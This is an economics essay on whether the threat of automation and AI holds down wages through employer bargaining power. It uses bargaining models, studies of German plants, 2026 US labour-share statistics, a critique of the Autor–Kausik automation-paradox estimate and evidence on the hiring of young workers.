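Employers may be able to use AI to hold down pay without installing it. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue in the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024) that slow wage growth for most US workers comes from policy decisions that shifted power to employers. They point to the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. They argue that technology has had little to do with it, and that the best AI policy for workers would be to strengthen their bargaining position.

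Part of this conflicts with the results of Acemoglu and Restrepo, who attribute about half of the growth in inequality between groups to automation. The disagreement is smaller for average pay, because they estimate that automation's effect on the average wage was close to zero, so other factors could explain why pay grew slowly.

Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Robots or Workers?*, use a bargaining model to show how a threat can affect wages. In the model, firms and workers need time to find each other. When they meet, they divide the gain from working together, and the amount each side receives depends on what it would have if the talks failed. Suppose a worker would bring in $30 an hour, and turning the job down to keep searching is worth $16 an hour to the worker. If an empty post is worth nothing to the firm, the gain is $14, and splitting it equally gives a wage of $23.

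Now suppose the firm could automate the post later, which makes an empty post worth $6 an hour. The gain from hiring shrinks to $8, and the wage falls to $20 before the firm has automated anything. This time the worker's marginal product stays at $30, so the ratio of product to pay rises from 1.3 to 1.5.

In the model, the option to automate also makes vacancies more valuable, so firms create more of them, which can offset some of the jobs lost to robots. The threat of automation is strongest in booms, when automating is most profitable, so wages rise less than they otherwise would. Leduc and Liu make the same argument in the published version, *Automation, Bargaining Power* (2024).

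### Does the threat lower pay in practice?

*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) combined US survey data on wages with an index of how easily machines could do each job. The threat of automation lowered wages in more automatable jobs, even where firms had not adopted the technology, and experience in the occupation added less to workers' pay in those jobs. The effect was larger in labour markets with more union members.

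Lower pay in automatable jobs doesn't by itself show that bargaining is the cause, because a machine that every employer can buy also lowers a competitive wage. To separate the effect of bargaining from that of competition, economists have to measure pay relative to the marginal product.

Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, estimated the gap between pay and marginal product at German manufacturing plants between 1997 and 2018. The average plant paid workers 79 cents for each euro of their marginal product, and the median plant paid 89 cents. Byambasuren then compared areas whose industries were more or less exposed to industrial robots. Robots might spread fastest where employers were already gaining power for other reasons, so Byambasuren predicted each area's exposure from the use of robots in other high-income European countries. Greater exposure increased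 employers' power over workers in routine jobs in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker.

That is the most direct evidence that the threat of automation widens the gap, but it covers only one type of worker in part of one country. The average markdown across German manufacturing fell over the same period, so any effect of robots was too small or too local to outweigh whatever was reducing the average. Byambasuren also cites a study of French manufacturers in which information technology played only a minor part in workers' bargaining power.

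The estimated production function may also miss part of what robots change, which would create the false markdown described in the previous section. But this error would probably affect plants in areas with strong unions too. The effect is concentrated where unions are weak, which is evidence of a real change in bargaining power.

Arnoud finds a larger effect where unions are stronger, while Byambasuren finds one where they are weaker. Both could be right, because they measure different things. Union members often earn rents, so they have more pay to lose when the threat of automation becomes credible. But a union may also stop an employer from pushing pay further below the marginal product.

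### The competitive reply

An economist who believes that labour markets are competitive would object that $16 is too low for the worker's alternative, because someone who brings in $30 should soon find another employer willing to pay nearly that much. If the alternative is worth $28, the firm can gain at most $2 by hiring, which is less than the $6 an empty post is worth. The firm will automate the post, and the worker will go to the other employer at $28. Automation then replaces the worker in that post but does not lower the worker's pay. Leduc and Liu's results partly support this objection, since they find that the threat of automation holds wages down less when the labour market is more competitive.

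The reply is convincing where workers can move easily, but evidence on how slowly people leave low-paying employers suggests many cannot. It also holds only if other employers have no cheap machine of their own.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives a broader version of the reply, arguing that the effect of more automation on average wages depends on the amount of capital per worker. For each capital-labour ratio, the average wage is highest at a particular labour share. If labour's actual share is above that level, automation lowers the share and raises the wage. In the task model described earlier, the wage also peaks partway through automation. The paper estimates that further automation would raise average wages, although it could also increase inequality and lower pay in some sectors.

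Acemoglu and Restrepo agree that automation raises the average wage when there are no rents and firms can produce more machines at a constant cost. The 4.5% gain is their estimate for that case. The competitive argument therefore correctly predicts that automation raised the average wage over 1980–2016, but it overstates the gain ninefold if their estimate of lost rents is correct.

### Would stronger bargaining help?

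*Automation and occupational wage trends*, a 2019 OECD working paper, provides some support for the Economic Policy Institute's position. Collective bargaining mattered more for wage growth in highly routine occupations than in others, and those occupations lost coverage faster when national coverage declined. In the US, pay in highly routine occupations fell behind pay in low-wage occupations, but it might have kept up until 2015 if union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level.

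The same paper suggests that higher relative pay in automatable occupations may increasingly reduce employment there. This fits the example of the $24 machine. A union that raises pay from $20 to $27 gives the employer a reason to buy a machine that was not worth buying before. But the outcome depends on where pay started. If an employer with power over wages pays $20 to workers who bring in $30, raising everyone's pay to $24 lowers the cost of hiring another worker from about $30 to $24, and the firm no longer gains from a machine that costs $25.

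Acemoglu and Restrepo note that the inefficiency in their model does not arise if firms and workers bargain over the number of jobs as well as the wage. In the example, the worker would lose $7 an hour from automation and the firm would gain only $3, so both would be better off if the worker kept the job at, say, $23. Byambasuren points out that German unions usually bargain over pay and leave employment to the firm, which makes such agreements rare.

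## What do records of pay and labour's share show so far?

National statistics record what workers earn and what businesses produce, but not what one more worker would have added. They therefore show whether labour's share of income is constant and whether pay rises as fast as productivity, but give only indirect evidence on whether the wage equals the marginal product. In the United States, labour's share is at its lowest recorded level, and since 2017 pay has risen about half as fast as productivity.

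### The American figures

Labour's share of output in US businesses averaged 62.4% in the 1980s, according to Scheid (2026) at S&P Global. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that it fell from 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. The latest official percentage is 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). An index in the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows a further drop of 0.7% in the third quarter, or about a third of a percentage point. The Bureau often revises recent quarters, so the latest figures may change a little.

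In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labour's share by dividing pay by the output of nonfarm businesses, which make up about 76% of the economy. Pay includes wages, salaries and employers' contributions to benefits. Output excludes government, nonprofit institutions and the value of living in one's own house.

The income of the self-employed is harder to classify because a shop owner's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop. The Bureau assumes they earn the same per hour for their work as employees in the same sector. Suppose employees work 90% of all hours and receive 48% of output. The Bureau would add 5.3% of output for the self-employed, giving a labour share of 53.3%. If the self-employed earned 50% more per hour for their work than employees, the true share would be 56%.

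Other measures give different levels for labour's share. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses Commerce Department figures for pay and benefits as a share of income in the whole economy, including government and housing. On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income.

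When labour's share falls, pay grows more slowly than productivity, if both are measured using the same prices. Between 2017 and the second quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses rose by 20%. Hourly pay rose by 9.5% after adjusting for consumer prices, and by 12.6% after adjusting for the prices of what businesses sell. The wage rule concerns the 12.6% figure, because a firm compares a worker's pay with the value of the worker's output. The gap between 12.6% and 20% reflects the fall in labour's share. The gap between 9.5% and 12.6% arose because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of business output, which reduced what wages could buy but did not change how firms and workers divided the proceeds.

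### Most of the fall came before AI

The Bureau's index of labour's share was about 6% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2017, and about 17% lower than in 2000. So roughly two thirds of the decline since 2000 happened before 2017, years before companies started using generative AI.

Journalists and economists disagree about why labour's share is low. Scheid attributes it at least partly to the adoption of AI. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the movement of manufacturing jobs abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, argues in an interview for *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to older automation, capital spending and firms hiring less after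 overstaffing during the recovery from the pandemic.

Labour's share fell by 1.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about twice the average annual pace since 2000. That is consistent with an effect of AI, but the series is erratic. The share fell by only 0.7% in the year to the end of 2025, and one year of faster decline isn't enough to establish a new trend.

### Different causes of the same fall

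Labour's share of income is (1−α)/(μν), where μ is the price markup and ν the wage markdown. It can therefore fall because technology has changed the exponents or because firms have gained power over customers or workers. If the production function is CES with σ above 1, it can also fall because capital has become more abundant. Each change in this table would, on its own, take labour's share from its 1980s average of 62.4% to 52.8%:

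| What changes | Change required | Wage as a fraction of marginal product |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's exponent in Cobb-Douglas | From 0.624 to 0.528 | Stays at 1 |
| Effective capital per effective worker, with σ = 1.25 | Rises about sevenfold | Stays at 1 |
| Markup times markdown | Rises from 1 to 1.18 | Falls from 1 to 0.85 |

Only the last row is inconsistent with competitive pricing. The falling share is strong evidence against the combination of competitive pay and a Cobb-Douglas function with constant exponents, but it doesn't show which assumption has failed.

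The capital explanation needs σ to be above 1, which is higher than most estimates.

High profits do not settle the question either. Roytburg reports that corporate margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026. But a company's accounts usually combine the return on machines it owns with any extra profit from market power. If automation raised α, companies would own more of the inputs that earn income, and their recorded profits would rise even with no markup.

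### Which workers lost ground

Automation affects some occupations and industries much more than others. If it is an important cause of changes in wages, the workers whose tasks machines took over should have lost the most. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2021), which preceded their study of worker rents and also compared 500 demographic groups. They found that 50–70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades came from relative wage declines among groups that specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries.

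They also checked whether their measure of displacement reflected other changes in the same industries. Offshoring accounted for a small part of the effect. Rising market power, higher markups and the decline of unions did not appear to play a major role in wage inequality.

This supports the view that automation changed which workers firms wanted. It is weaker evidence about the gap between pay and marginal product, because the study compares groups of workers. If every employer cut pay from the full marginal product to 85% of it, every group's wage would fall by 15% and relative wages would stay the same, so the comparison would not show the change. A rise in employer power would appear only if it was larger for some groups than for others.

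### Why labour's share rose at the typical firm

Evidence on individual firms at first seems to contradict the automation explanation. The US labour share fell from 62% in the 1980s to 55% in 2012, and in manufacturing it fell by 20 percentage points. But at the median manufacturing firm it rose from 71% to 74%, according to earlier studies cited in *Not a Typical Firm* (Hubmer and Restrepo, 2023). If all firms had used the same technology and replaced workers with machines, labour's share should have fallen at the median firm too.

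Some economists concluded that sales had moved to a few top firms with high markups and low labour shares. Hubmer and Restrepo show that automation can produce the same pattern if automating a task has a fixed cost. A car manufacturer that wants robots to do its welding must pay engineers to reorganise the plant and program the machines. This work costs the same however many cars the manufacturer makes, so automating is worthwhile for a large manufacturer but perhaps not for a small one.

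In a hypothetical industry, one firm produces 55% of output and nine produce 5% each. All ten start with a labour share of 71%. When capital becomes cheaper, the large firm automates and its labour share drops to 40%. The small firms keep their old methods, in which workers and machines complement each other, so cheaper capital raises their labour share to 74%. The median firm's labour share rises by 3 percentage points, while the industry's falls to 55%.

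Two sets of data support this account. In a survey of 300,000 US firms, the largest 1% of firms in an industry were 1.7 times as likely to use robots, specialised software and similar technologies as firms somewhat above the median size. Hubmer and Restrepo also estimated the Cobb-Douglas capital exponent, which is the percentage increase in output from 1% more capital, for publicly traded companies. It rose from 0.11 in the 1960s and 1970s to 0.31 after 2000 at the largest manufacturers, but only from 0.09 to 0.17 at the largest companies in other industries.

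They then calculated which combination of cheaper capital and better access to customers would reproduce the changes in each sector between 1982 and 2012. Better access lets the most productive firms expand, which moves sales towards firms with high markups. In manufacturing, cheaper capital explained most of the fall in labour's share. In retail, the shift towards high-markup firms explained about 20% of the fall in labour's share and 90% of the rise in sales concentration.

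Hubmer and Restrepo's estimates show no increase in the aggregate manufacturing markup. An earlier draft of their paper, *Not a Typical Firm* (2021), notes that Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle reached the same conclusion from census data once they allowed technology to differ between firms. Ignoring such differences can create a false markup or a false markdown.

For manufacturing, then, a change in the exponents explains the fall in labour's share better than a rise in markups does. But Hubmer and Restrepo's calculation considers only two causes and leaves out employers' power over wages. Some of the estimates described earlier show markdowns rising sharply in manufacturing over the same period. If those estimates are right, the calculation attributes some of what employers gained by underpaying workers to cheaper capital.

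### The claim that a falling share raised wages

Labour's total pay can rise even as its share of output falls, if output grows enough. *Resolving the automation paradox*, by David Autor and B. N. Kausik, states this as a theorem and estimates how much the falling share contributed to American wages.

Write λ for labour's share, y for output per hour and k for capital per hour of work. The argument has three steps:

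1. By definition, the hourly wage is λy.
2. With constant returns to scale, y depends only on k and on the technology. Autor and Kausik label each available technology by the labour share it produces, so y is a function of k and λ.
3. Reducing λ gives workers a smaller fraction of output but may raise output. At the labour share that maximises the wage, a small change in λ has equal and opposite effects through these two channels.

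That best share depends only on k. Automation therefore raises the wage only while the actual share is above the best one. The algebra is correct, but to find the best share, Autor and Kausik also need to know how output changes as one technology replaces another.

They use a CES function with σ close to 1. The US data cover 1954–2019, and the data for Japan and ten European countries, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, run from 1995 to 2020 or 2021. They estimate σ at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries together. In all twelve countries they find that labour's share is above the level that maximises wages, with the smallest effect in Italy and the largest in Denmark.

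By one estimate, a 1% fall in labour's share in the United States raises the wage by 2.4%. Labour's share fell by an average of 0.1% a year, which added about 0.24 percentage points to annual wage growth, or about 16% of the total growth of roughly 1.5% a year. In the other eleven countries, labour's share rose slightly, which by the same method reduced wage growth by about 6%.

Autor and Kausik state that the argument assumes competition. They expect a fall in labour's share caused by firms gaining market power to lower wages directly, without the offsetting rise in output.

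### The result depends on the unit of capital

When σ is 1, the production function is Cobb-Douglas and the wage is λ A k^(1−λ). Taking logarithms gives

ln w = ln λ + ln A + (1−λ) ln k

Autor and Kausik treat A as independent of λ. Differentiating with respect to λ, with A and k held constant, then shows that a 1% rise in labour's share changes the wage by

1 − λ ln k

percent. The trouble is that k has a unit. Economists can measure capital per hour in dollars, thousands of dollars or cents, and the logarithm of k depends on which they choose. The table takes an economy with a labour share of 0.6 and $150 of capital per hour of work:

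| Unit of capital | k | 1 − λ ln k | Effect of a 1% fall in labour's share on the wage | Share that maximises the wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cents | 15,000 | −4.8 | +4.8% | 10% |
| Dollars | 150 | −2.0 | +2.0% | 20% |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.15 | +2.1 | −2.1% | 100% |

All three rows describe the same economy. When capital is measured in dollars, automation appears to raise wages until labour's share has fallen to 20%, but when it is measured in thousands of dollars, any automation appears to lower them. Changing the unit cannot change what anyone earns, so the formula does not measure the effect of automation.

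The error comes from holding A constant. If the capital stock is restated in thousands of dollars, A has to be multiplied by 1000^(1−λ) to leave output unchanged. Because that multiplier depends on λ, an economist who holds A constant in one unit while labour's share falls is letting it change in the other. Each choice of unit therefore implies a different assumption about how much new technology raises output. The example in the first section, where α rose from 1/3 to 0.7, had the same limitation.

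Using the US estimate of σ instead of 1 barely changes the results. The dollar figure becomes −2.1 and the figure in thousands stays at +2.1. Changing the unit would also change the estimate of σ, but σ would have to be about 0.05 for the figure in thousands to fall to −2.0.

The theorem has a related weakness. It takes as given the output of every technology at every k, which already includes all the information about how productive automation is. Once that output is specified, the best labour share depends only on k. In this application, the unit of capital determines much of the specification.

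The choice of currency affects the estimate in the same way. Autor and Kausik converted Japanese data to euros at 0.00744 euros per yen. If they had left the capital stock in yen, k would have been 134 times as large, and with a labour share of 0.6 the estimated benefit of a 1% fall in labour's share would have been 2.9 percentage points higher.

The task model avoids this problem by using the ratio of a worker's cost to a machine's cost for the same task, which has no unit. Using 150 in place of this ratio amounts to assuming that a machine saves more than 99% of the cost of each newly automated task. With the 30% saving that Acemoglu and Restrepo take from industrial robots, a 1% fall in labour's share would lower the wage by about 0.8% if the capital stock stayed the same. The falling share would then have reduced US wage growth by about 0.08 percentage points a year instead of adding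 0.24, before counting any investment that automation encouraged.

Choosing better units would still leave another problem. Economists usually calculate the growth of A by Solow's method, as the growth in output per hour that extra capital does not explain. When a machine does a task more cheaply than a worker, the saving raises output, so it is already part of A. If the productivity data were calculated this way, adding a separate gain from the falling labour share would count the saving twice.

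The 16% figure therefore cannot be used as evidence that automation raised wages. The broader conclusion could still be right, because automation raises the average wage when investors can supply more capital at the same cost and displaced workers do not lose rents.

### Fewer openings for young workers

Employment records can show an effect of AI sooner than labour's share can, because they show which occupations are changing. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

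Both findings suggest that AI may have reduced demand for some young workers, but they do not show whether those workers earn their marginal product, because competitive employers and employers with power over wages would both hire fewer of them. Suppose a competitive firm pays junior analysts $20 an hour, and AI takes over enough of their work that the last analyst hired now brings in only $18. The firm stops replacing analysts who leave until the last one brings in $20 again. An employer with power over wages might pay $20 to analysts who bring in $30 at the margin. If AI lowers that to $27, this employer also hires fewer analysts, although the last one still brings in much more than $20.

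A drop in hiring may not mean that young workers produce less today. For firms that defer pay, such as the accounting firms described earlier, a new employee is partly an investment. If managers expect AI to do much of the work of senior staff in ten years, they may hire fewer graduates now even though graduates are as productive as before.

Average pay can be misleading too. Suppose a firm has 50 junior employees earning $40,000 and 50 senior ones earning $80,000, for an average of $60,000. If it cuts the number of juniors to 30, average pay rises to $65,000 without anyone getting a raise. Economists who see only this 8% increase might conclude that AI had made the remaining workers more valuable. To avoid this mistake, they have to follow the same people over time or compare pay within the same job and level of experience.

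The employment evidence is more relevant to another assumption in macroeconomic simulations, that everyone works and only the wage adjusts. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer graduates while keeping their existing staff, much of the loss falls on people who do not get a job, and a model with one wage and full employment cannot represent that loss. Testing whether wages equal marginal products would require both pay and estimated marginal products for comparable workers before and after their employers adopted AI, much as Byambasuren estimated the gap between the two at German plants as robots spread.
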